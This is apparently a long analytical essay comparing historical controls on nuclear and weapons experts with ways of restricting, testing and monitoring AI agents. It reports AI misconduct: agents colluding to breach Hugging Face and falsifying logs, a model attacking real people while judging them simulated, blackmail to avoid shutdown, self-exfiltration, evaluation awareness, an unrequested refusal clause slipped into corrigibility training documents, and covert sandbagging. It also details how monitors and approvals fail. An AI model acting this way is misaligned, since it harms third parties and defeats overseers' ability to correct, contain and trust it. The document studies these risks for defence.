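The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan is the best-known example of someone who took nuclear knowledge home. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 the firm sent him to Urenco's plant at Almelo for about two weeks to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help. He went to Pakistan in December 1975 and stayed there.

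Khan took designs for two types of centrifuge and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. The list may have been as useful as the designs, since European companies later sold Pakistan steel tubes, vacuum valves and other equipment, often legally.

A. Q. Khan still lacked some of the practical knowledge, so he wrote from Pakistan to former colleagues in the Netherlands asking for technical details. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets through such letters, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned.

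Pakistan enriched a little uranium in 1978 and was making weapons-grade material by the early 1980s. According to Khan, it could have tested a bomb at the end of 1984, nine years after he left the Netherlands. It first tested one in 1998. China supplied a bomb design and, by Khan's account, about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, so Pakistan would probably have needed longer on its own.

Pakistan's case partly supports the research on tacit knowledge. Pakistan could not build a bomb quickly from stolen drawings, but a metallurgist who had never designed a centrifuge still brought home enough to start a successful programme. A nine-year wait was acceptable to a country that expected to face a nuclear-armed India for decades.

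Khan's later customers are a useful comparison because they bought his designs but lacked his experience. Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from his network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a full cascade, a linked set of centrifuges, until 2006. War, secrecy and a negotiated pause caused some of the delay. Libya bought thousands of parts and a bomb design but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

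Better pay would probably not have kept Khan in Amsterdam. He had a good job there, and seems to have left because of patriotism and ambition. Need-to-know rules would have been more useful, since the firm gave him access to documents as a translator even though his own work did not require them. The firm moved him away from centrifuges in October 1975, after he had aroused suspicion, but by then he had what he needed.

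### What it cost to make them stay

The grants cost little per scientist. By March 2001 the United States had committed $133.9 million to Science Center projects, or about $5,500 for each year that a senior scientist took part.

| Measure | Approximate cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| American grants through the science centres, 1994–2001 | $5,500 per senior scientist per year | Part-time pay, junior staff and equipment |
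| Soros grant, 1993 | $500 once | About a year's salary |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, to December 2000 | $43,000 per job | Mostly part-time work, plus community projects |
| Top Secret investigation, recent years | Somewhat over $5,000 once | A background check |

American prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so a year of grants cost about as much as two Top Secret investigations do today. The grants also produced research, whereas an investigation only helps an agency decide whom to trust. Bunn and colleagues estimated that a senior Russian scientist cost about $10,000 a year, compared with up to $250,000, including overheads, for an American expert. They suggested hiring Russians to help clean up nuclear waste, which both countries needed to do.

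Comparable figures for exit bans and closed cities are hard to find. Russia gave Sergey Soltysyak, the officer at the Baikonur launch site, a 20 per cent pay rise for accepting a possible travel ban, but most people under such bans got nothing. Much of the burden of coercion fell outside the government's budget, on people such as scientists who lost careers abroad and families who lived behind the fences.

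The grants were cheap because Russia was so poor that $22 a day was a generous wage. A government that wanted to keep AI engineers at home would have to compete with companies that have offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, and it is unclear whether it could offer an AI agent anything. The Russians also valued the chance to attend conferences abroad and meet Western colleagues, which the Science Center paid for and an exit ban would have prevented.

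## Restricting and watching AI agents by the same methods

Grants kept Russian scientists at home by giving them a reason to stay. Nobody knows how to give an AI agent such a reason, but many of the older controls did not depend on the expert's consent. A guard can search a bag whether or not its owner is loyal. Restricting access and monitoring behavior are therefore the controls most likely to carry over from experts to AI agents.

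| Control on a person | What it becomes for an AI agent | What is easier | What is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit ban | Guarding the model weights | The weights rarely have a good reason to leave | A thief can copy them and leave the original in place |
| Compartment | Narrow permissions for each task | The company can grant access for minutes | Agents are useful partly because they read so much |
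| Clearance | Testing before deployment | Testers can repeat a situation thousands of times | The model may suspect a test |
| Two-person rule | A second approval before a risky act | Another AI model can answer in seconds | Copies of one model share its flaws |
| Continuous vetting | Logs and automated monitors | Nearly every action can leave a record | People can't read it all |

### Agents as insiders

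Martin and Mercer argue that the definition of an insider also fits an AI system if "entity" replaces "person". They then look for an AI equivalent of each measure that organisations use against human insiders.

Vetting is the hardest measure to apply to AI agents, since a model has no passport, school record or debts to check. The measures used once someone has access apply almost unchanged. An organisation can limit what an agent may open, check what data it sends out, monitor it, give staff a way to report odd behaviour, and investigate the reports. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, similarly divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

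Martin and Mercer think an AI system that is trustworthy when deployed could go wrong later, as most known human insider threats did after they joined their organisations. New data might change its behaviour, well-meaning developers might keep altering its instructions, or an outsider might give it hostile ones.

They wrote in early 2025 and had few cases to draw on, one of which was a small robot in a Shanghai showroom that persuaded twelve others to leave with it. They also attributed most apparent deceit by AI models to training data and ambiguous instructions. The evidence is much stronger now. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, lists incidents from this year in which agents running on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models got into outside organisations' computers.

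*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, bases its argument on American security policy. Apollo tests AI models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that their developers or users did not intend. The memorandum points out that the government's definition of insider risk requires only authorised access and an action that could damage national security. The definition does not require malice, so officials can apply it to a model without deciding whether the model has intentions.

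According to Apollo, AI models already run on classified American military networks, and the Pentagon's own AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. Yet most of the government's rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme that must watch every cleared analyst may not have to watch a model that reads the same files. New wording could close this gap fairly easily.

Apollo goes further and calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a reasonable description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it. But it is a poor guide to choosing controls, because an agent can run in many places at once and a company can test it in ways that no employee would tolerate.

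### Guarding the weights

States banned experts from leaving because their skills would leave with them. For an AI model, the equivalent is stopping anyone from copying the weights out of the company. The agent itself might also try to copy them. Apollo lists "self-exfiltration", a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, among the behaviours that researchers have seen in experiments.

The same precautions help stop a thief, a bribed engineer or the model itself from taking the weights. The company can keep the weights on as few machines as possible, limit how much data those machines may send out, and require two people to approve any copy. Moving a large model's weights should be noticeable because they fill so much storage, whereas Fuchs could carry the important facts about the bomb out of Los Alamos in his head.

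In other respects the problem is worse, because a model can be copied. Qian Xuesen could not be in California and Beijing at the same time, and his absence would have been obvious. Someone who copies a model leaves the original running, so its owner may not learn of the theft for months.

Stolen weights also lack the protection that tacit knowledge gave to lasers and bombs. Even with A. Q. Khan's stolen designs, Pakistan needed about nine years before it was nearly able to test a bomb. A thief with the weights and enough suitable chips could use the model almost at once, because the weights already contain the skill. The chips are the main remaining barrier, which is a good reason to control them as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

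Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, much as Qian's knowledge of American rockets became outdated while he waited in Los Angeles. But meanwhile, the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model without a monitor. Every other control in the table works only on copies the company still holds.

### Narrow permissions

Groves gave most of his workers only the information their task required. A company can be stricter with an AI agent, for example by giving it access to one folder for only ten minutes. An agent also normally starts a new session with no memory of the last one, unless the company has given it a memory or trains the model on old sessions, whereas an engineer can't forget a design on request.

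Firms often don't want to be this strict. Martin and Mercer note that firms use AI partly because it can work through far more material than a person could, so they tend to give it wide access. Access also grows. Employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep, and an agent might persuade an administrator that it needs more access to finish its task.

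Permissions must also cover who can give the agent orders. *The next insider threat doesn’t have a pulse*, an SC Media column by Dor Sarig, whose company sells security for AI agents, describes an agent that sorts support emails and has exactly the access it needs. If a stranger's email contains instructions addressed to the agent, it may follow them, because its job is to read text and act on it, and a paragraph can be enough. At one large technology company, Sarig's firm found an agent that could propose changes to nearly a thousand private code repositories, and any message in the staff chat system could trigger it.

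Keeping agents apart from one another may be the hardest part. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

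OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have found the others. A conspiracy of 700 people would still be extraordinary. Groves could rely on workers in different buildings having different lives, friends and worries. These agents had nearly the same training and often the same problem, so those that found each other had little to disagree about.

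The obvious remedy is to tighten the compartments, as the UK AI Security Institute did after an incident of its own. It had given agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute paused its riskiest tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Most testing resumed around the end of September.

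Tighter limits make such tests less realistic, so the institute faces a version of the trade-off that Oppenheimer and Groves argued over. Tighter limits may also not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

### Tests in place of a background check

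An investigator vetting a person has to rely on that person's past, but testers can put a model in the situation that concerns them. They can give it a password it should not use, see what it does, then change one detail and try again. Martin and Mercer think that, with enough resources, an organisation might evaluate a model in a day, whereas a contractor's employee waits months for a clearance. They also suggest that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, works somewhat like a CV, and that the training data can be checked for bad influences, roughly as an applicant's associates would be.

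One set of tests covers every copy of the model. But developers replace models often, and each new version needs its own tests, just as a new applicant would. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original did.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with many tests. If a model does something harmful in a share *q* of sessions, the chance that *n* independent test sessions show no harm at all is:

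chance of seeing nothing = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 in 100,000, a model has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without showing the behaviour, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe. Testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. They can improve the odds by building situations that make harm more tempting, and Apollo recommends adversarial tests modelled on the job the agent will do.

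All this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would at work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic has examined the model's internal workings to try to measure how often it acts on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post's criticism that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed is fair. If awareness merely made the model more cautious, its clean record in tests is weaker evidence of its behaviour at work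 than it seems.

People always know when they are being vetted, and spies have practised for the polygraph. Agencies partly make up for this by watching employees for years afterwards. AI testers had some hope of doing better, because a model can't look outside the test to see whether it is real.

The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. The AI Security Institute investigated its own incident, in which the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

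A model that habitually suspects it is being tested can therefore look safer in testing and act worse outside it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Similarly, an officer who fired a live weapon would not keep his post just because he said he had thought it was an exercise.

### A second approval

The two-person rule is easy to copy in software. Before an agent deletes a database, sends money or changes its own permissions, the system can hold the action until someone else approves it, but finding a suitable approver is difficult.

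An agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, too many for a person to review carefully. An approver who is asked about every step will soon start clicking yes without checking, like the guards at Y-12 who grew tired of false alarms. People can keep up if the agent asks only about the most serious steps, but someone must decide in advance which steps those are, and many small steps that each look harmless may together cause harm.

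The approver also has to understand the request. An officer in a missile silo knows what turning the key does, but as agents become better than their overseers at programming or cryptography, an overseer may read a proposed change without seeing what is wrong with it. Soviet officials were in the same position when they funded designers whose work they could not judge, except that they could wait for a test flight to see whether a design worked.

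Another AI model can keep up with the agent and may understand its work, but it could have the same fault. The figure of one pair of spies in 144 million came from multiplying two chances of one in 12,000, which is valid only if they are independent. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever leads the first to propose a harmful act may well lead the second to approve it. In the worst case, the chance stays at one in 12,000 even with the second approval.

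Martin and Mercer propose having models from different vendors check each other, somewhat as colleagues notice odd behaviour in one another. This should help, but by an unknown amount. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and Järviniemi and colleagues found the same bad reasoning in several companies' models. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, says that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant but that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Both models came from the same developer, so the attack is weak evidence of what a rival's model would have done.

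A sensible arrangement would have AI approve most actions and require human approval for the few that nobody could undo, such as copying the model's weights.

### A million sessions a day

Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name sat in the FBI's logs for years. An AI agent's records can be much fuller, including every file it opened, every command it ran, and often the text in which it reasoned about what to do next. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well overseers can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

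Since nobody can read every session, companies use automated monitors, often other AI models, to pick out the ones to review. These monitors face the same base-rate problem that undermined the polygraph. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
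|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 | about 998,991 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or roughly one in 112. That is hardly better than the polygraph at its low threshold, where one in 200 people who failed was a spy. But a false alarm does much less damage here, because it takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas an innocent employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career. At ten minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 168 hours to review, or a day's work for 21 people, which a company with a million sessions a day can afford.

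It can also run a second check, which the National Research Council could not find for detecting spies. Suppose a slower and more careful monitor rereads the 1,009 sessions, flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 99 per cent of the rest. About 8 harmful and 10 harmless sessions remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. The gain depends on the second monitor making different mistakes from the first, which identical copies of a model may not do.

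Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale after finding that its models had got into outside systems during tests. The company searched roughly 481 million records of past sessions. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

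That is about one real case for every 2.3 million records flagged, a far lower rate than in the example, but the search was still practical because a model did the reading. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four cases because it left out the set of records that contained it. That case dated from January and was found only in August. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude, so a fault that made the model misbehave might also have made it overlook the misbehaviour.

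METR's investigators had a similar experience with far fewer records. Their transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were extremely long, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

The example makes two further assumptions that favour the defender. The first is that harmful sessions are no harder to spot than the monitor's average suggests. Martin and Mercer, writing for RUSI, predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can absorb more information and are better at seeing patterns in it. In the July incident, agents worked on ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed. The false entries were all small, and Greenblatt writes that they were easy to notice.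 Hanssen could read the FBI's logs, but he is not known to have altered them. Companies would be wise to keep an agent's records on machines it can't reach.

The second assumption is that harmful sessions occur at a steady rate of ten a day. Copies of one model are more likely to go wrong together, with no harmful sessions for weeks and then hundreds at once. A cluster is easier to detect, because a monitor that catches most harmful sessions is unlikely to miss all 700, but it leaves much less time to respond. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A week is quick compared with the almost nine years that Ames spied before his arrest, but the agents had needed only about three days to go from their first message to the attack.

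Monitoring may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A company whose monitor catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour this year may therefore get a lower figure with its next model.

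### Withdrawing access

Removing an employee who raises concerns about safety can take so long that, as with Nidal Hasan, nobody tries. A company can stop an AI agent in seconds and, under present law, doesn't owe it a hearing. It can also act on weaker evidence than it would need against a person, since it can restart the agent if the alarm proves false.

Because agents work so fast, safeguards must act quickly. Sarig argues that by the time a person reads about a dangerous action in a log, it is too late, so the system must block the action before it happens. A monitor would therefore have to interrupt work without asking anyone. In the example above, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions a day. An interruption would be a nuisance to someone drafting a letter, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could itself cause harm.

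In its memorandum, Apollo asks the government to settle such questions beforehand with written rules on what behaviour disqualifies a model from access, how to contain it, how to withdraw its authority, and who then reviews the case. The adjudicative guidelines already do something similar for clearance holders. Rules for AI agents would also have to specify how many copies to stop. If one copy of a model does something dangerous because of a flaw in its weights, every other copy has the same flaw. By contrast, when the FBI arrested Hanssen, it had no reason to suspend every other agent who had trained with him.

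The safe course is then to withdraw them all, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though for legal reasons. An employer that has given most of a department's work to a single model would in effect suspend the whole department over one bad report, and may hesitate for the same reason Groves kept Oppenheimer. Keeping an older model or a rival developer's model ready to take over would make the decision easier, though staff would have to practise the switch beforehand.

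## Motive, punishment and moral cost in people and in AI agents

A company that suspends an AI agent loses some work, but the agent may lose nothing it values. The human experts subject to earlier controls had a great deal to lose. Professor Roth received a four-year prison sentence at 72, Soviet citizens could lose their jobs for applying to emigrate, and the prisoners in Tupolev's bureau faced a return to the camps if they failed. When the Russian state became too weak to threaten its weapons scientists much, family and patriotism still kept most of them in the country. Guards and fences only had to stop the minority who were not restrained by fear of punishment, family or patriotism.

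An AI agent has no children or pension, and confinement would hardly change its normal working conditions. It may still act as though some outcomes matter to it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. One model reasoned that shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, the goal its instructions had given it. As far as its reasoning shows, continuing to run mattered to it only as a means to that goal.

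### What could count as a penalty

An owner can threaten an agent with deletion, retraining or less computing power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that this would deter an advanced system whose goals differ from its owner's, because such a system already expects the owner to switch it off or reprogram it. The owner has a commercial reason to do so, since a model that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent.

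A rough formula makes the point clearer. Suppose an agent puts a value *V* on continuing to run and could gain *G* by breaking a rule. Let *c* be the chance that the owner catches it and shuts it down for that, and *s* the chance that the owner will shut it down anyway. If the agent behaves, it can expect (1 − *s*) × *V*. If it breaks the rule, it can expect *G* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*) × *V*. The threat therefore works only if:

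*c* × (1 − *s*) × *V* > *G*

With *V* at 100 and a 90 per cent chance of getting caught, an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of being shut down anyway would need a gain of more than 81 to break the rule. If its chance of shutdown is 95 per cent, any gain above 4.5 is enough. An official who expects to keep the job until retirement is closer to the first case, while an AI model is closer to the second because developers replace their models often.

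The formula also assumes that each agent cares about its own survival. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that, in the July attack on Hugging Face, coordinating agents steered others that were running out of budget towards experiments that would help the group. They told one agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The word comes from video games, so it is weak evidence of what the agents valued. But a threat to one copy will do little if the other copies carry on with the same goal.

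Threats may even cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In the blackmail tests, the prospect of shutdown triggered the misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters usually do in such stories. If they are right, a harsher threat would make the prompt more like such a story rather than deter the misconduct.

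Governments can still punish the companies, which have money to lose and executives who fear prison. Salib and Goldstein expect laws that punish companies to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

### Whether a bargain would hold

The grants to Russian scientists worked through incentives rather than threats. Salib and Goldstein propose a similar approach for AI systems at least as capable as people. The law would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. People might then supply computing power for an AI system's own projects in return for, say, a cancer cure.

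Salib and Goldstein rejected the idea of giving AI systems a simple right not to be switched off. People could not credibly promise to honour it as the systems grew more powerful, and whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose. With trade, both sides gain. The illustrative numbers below show how this could change each side's choice.

| | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
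| Both keep the peace | 5 each | 11 each |
| Only one side attacks | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 2 each | 2 each |

Without trade, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of the 5 each would get from peace. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because an attack would destroy a valuable partner. But a side that expects an attack should still attack first, since 2 is better than 0. In this example, trade makes peace possible but not certain, and the outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do.

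Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could have it for longer than many expect, because even an AI system that was better at everything might gain by concentrating on what it did best and leaving some other tasks to people. They call the rights "not a panacea" and accept that, because nobody would be left to sue, no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side.

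A more basic difficulty is that a developer can retrain the model it has a contract with, and so change the model's goals. A dictator who broke his word to inventors still had to deal with the same inventors afterwards.

Ownership could also undermine containment. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away. A company could then hardly delete a dangerous model or stop it from moving its weights elsewhere. The paper leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves, which matters because a thousand copies might claim a thousand shares. It also considers the objection that a superintelligent system might sign the agreement while weak and break it once strong. It replies in part that AI systems would need the agreement for protection against each other. That would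 help if they were rivals, but the agents in July mostly cooperated.

Other proposals keep the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) finds no substantive legal obstacle to switching off a system that has rights, since courts already balance one person's rights against another's and require fair procedures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline for a while without permanently harming it. A company could therefore suspend a system first and hold a hearing later, much as commanders do in the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program. This is sensible treatment for a system that might have rights, but it is a weaker incentive, because the system still faces a real chance of shutdown.

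### Shaping character by training

States chose scientists for their loyalty and appealed to their patriotism, but could not rewrite anyone's character, which is roughly what AI developers try to do with their models. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to stop blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

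| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice worked best for its size, matching the largest set of examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text. This was surprising because the training used only conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

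Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate, broader audits. A developer who relied on this training would still have the misbehaviour, but the test would no longer reveal it. Models trained on the advice did better on both the test and the audits.

In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail. The documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

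Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical final training could end up with different values, depending on which statement of values the earlier documents described. This gives developers considerable influence over a model's character, but it also means they cannot infer the model's values from good behaviour in the final examples.

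Anthropic has used these techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which attacked real people during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident and three others partly to poor operational security, and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for an Anthropic research team in December, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

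The May results and the December statement are compatible. Some training clearly carried over to situations it had not covered. But Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of dilemmas, mostly on smaller models, and said they could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones.

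The hardest situations to prepare for are those in which a model could escape human control, which Carlsmith (2025) calls "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers cannot safely test a model in these situations, so they must predict how it will behave from situations where it could do little damage. General Groves had the same difficulty with Klaus Fuchs, whose conduct before he had secrets did not show what he would do once he had them.

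Developers can also try to rely less on character. Anthropic has studied a way to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch off.

### When a model holds back

A loyal character would also help prevent deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The officers who ran the sharashkas could not see what a prisoner held back, and a developer who asks a model for help with safety research is in much the same position. Disappointing work may mean that the problem is hard, that the model is not good enough, or that the model is holding back.

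Developers can check this best when they can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in another model, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measured whether each fix worked. Twenty-eight experienced people had up to eight hours each to do the same, and the best AI methods beat theirs. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the AI researchers had not worked on.

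If Claude had held back a lot, it would probably have lost to the people it was compared with. But now that it beats them, the comparison can't show how much better Claude might have done. The Soviet practice of giving German and Soviet teams the same project had a similar limit.

Many important problems have no such score. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding out what a model knows but does not report. People have to judge the work on these tasks themselves and may overlook errors. A model could then do harm through many slightly poor answers, none bad enough to raise suspicion.

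Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes a possible case. He used Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make a model accept correction from people, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he had not asked for, which let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The documents failed to make the model consent to objectionable retraining, although the same method worked for other unusual beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed Claude, it admitted adding the clause and said it could find no reason in its records. Claude may have objected to the task, or just copied a familiar idea about conscientious refusal. Lundqvist noticed the problem because he had a test for the result and other beliefs to compare it with.

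Developers have one advantage over the old captors, because they can examine a model's internal activity while it works. The British officers at Farm Hall could hear only what the scientists said aloud. Lindsey's team now gives internal activity more attention, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. But nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably enough to settle a case like Lundqvist's.

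### Whether containment could wrong an AI system

The controls on people harmed many who had done nothing wrong, from gay civil servants to the villagers who drank from the Techa River. Their interests clearly mattered, but the main question about AI is whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, as a person's do.

The philosopher Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that AI systems may soon have interests of this kind, and that restricting their behaviour or training them with reinforcement learning could harm them. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims reach a similar conclusion in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They point out that safety work commonly involves constraining, deceiving, surveilling and altering AI systems, which would raise serious ethical questions if done to humans or animals. They judge the tension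 between safety and welfare to be moderately strong, and recommend looking first for measures that serve both.

*Understand, align, cooperate* is more optimistic, arguing that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect people. Successful alignment is the clearest example, since a system that does not want to escape loses little when a company stops it. One objection is that making a being content with its confinement may itself wrong that being, as we would think if a state had done this to its physicists.

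Leaving AI systems unrestricted might not protect them. According to a comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power could create other AI systems for its own purposes and mistreat them freely.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, rejects the whole approach. He says in his essay that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness very likely arises only in living things. He objects that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude its moral status is deeply uncertain, Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that there may be something to protect. He is right that these statements are not evidence of an inner life, but for the same reason, denials from a model trained to make them would not be evidence against one.

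Suleyman's argument about containment does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He thinks a system that merely believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He has since called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt similar model welfare measures while he is in charge.

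The little available evidence suggests the opposite. Training on documents about Claude's constitution made blackmail less common. After the advice training, which also drew on the constitution, one model facing shutdown accepted it, reasoning that the new managers were entitled to make that decision. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test the passages on moral status separately, and Anthropic was assessing its own approach. A fairer test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with those passages and one without, and compare how they respond to shutdown and retraining. Li and colleagues' method seems well suited to this.

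Meanwhile, developers can choose controls that would do little harm even if a model has moral status. Denying an agent access to a folder takes very little from it, whereas closed cities cut people off from friends and relatives. Deleting a model's last copy or heavily retraining it would be much more serious. Keeping a retired model's weights costs little and leaves the decision open, though the company must guard them.

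### The cost to users and builders

Monitoring an AI agent also means monitoring people, because the log of an agent that sorts someone's email contains the email. In the earlier example of a company with a million sessions a day, reviewers would open about 1,000 harmless ones daily, some presumably about illnesses, divorces or legal trouble. Reading letters by hand limited how much Soviet censors could read. An AI monitor can read everything, and a government could use the same system to find critics or journalists' sources.

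Restrictions based on who someone is require even more intrusion. To obey the June order without shutting off its models for everyone, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from all its customers. The people who build AI already work under cameras and badge readers. The fear that spread among scientists of Chinese descent shows that suspicion can affect many people beyond those under investigation.

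Users, like captors, can be given deliberately weakened help without knowing it. Anthropic disclosed in its safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models would recognise requests to help develop advanced AI and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays Wired's report that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the restriction visible. A researcher who knows that a model is giving weaker help can complain or use another model. Even a visible restriction, though, requires the company to work out what each customer is trying to build.
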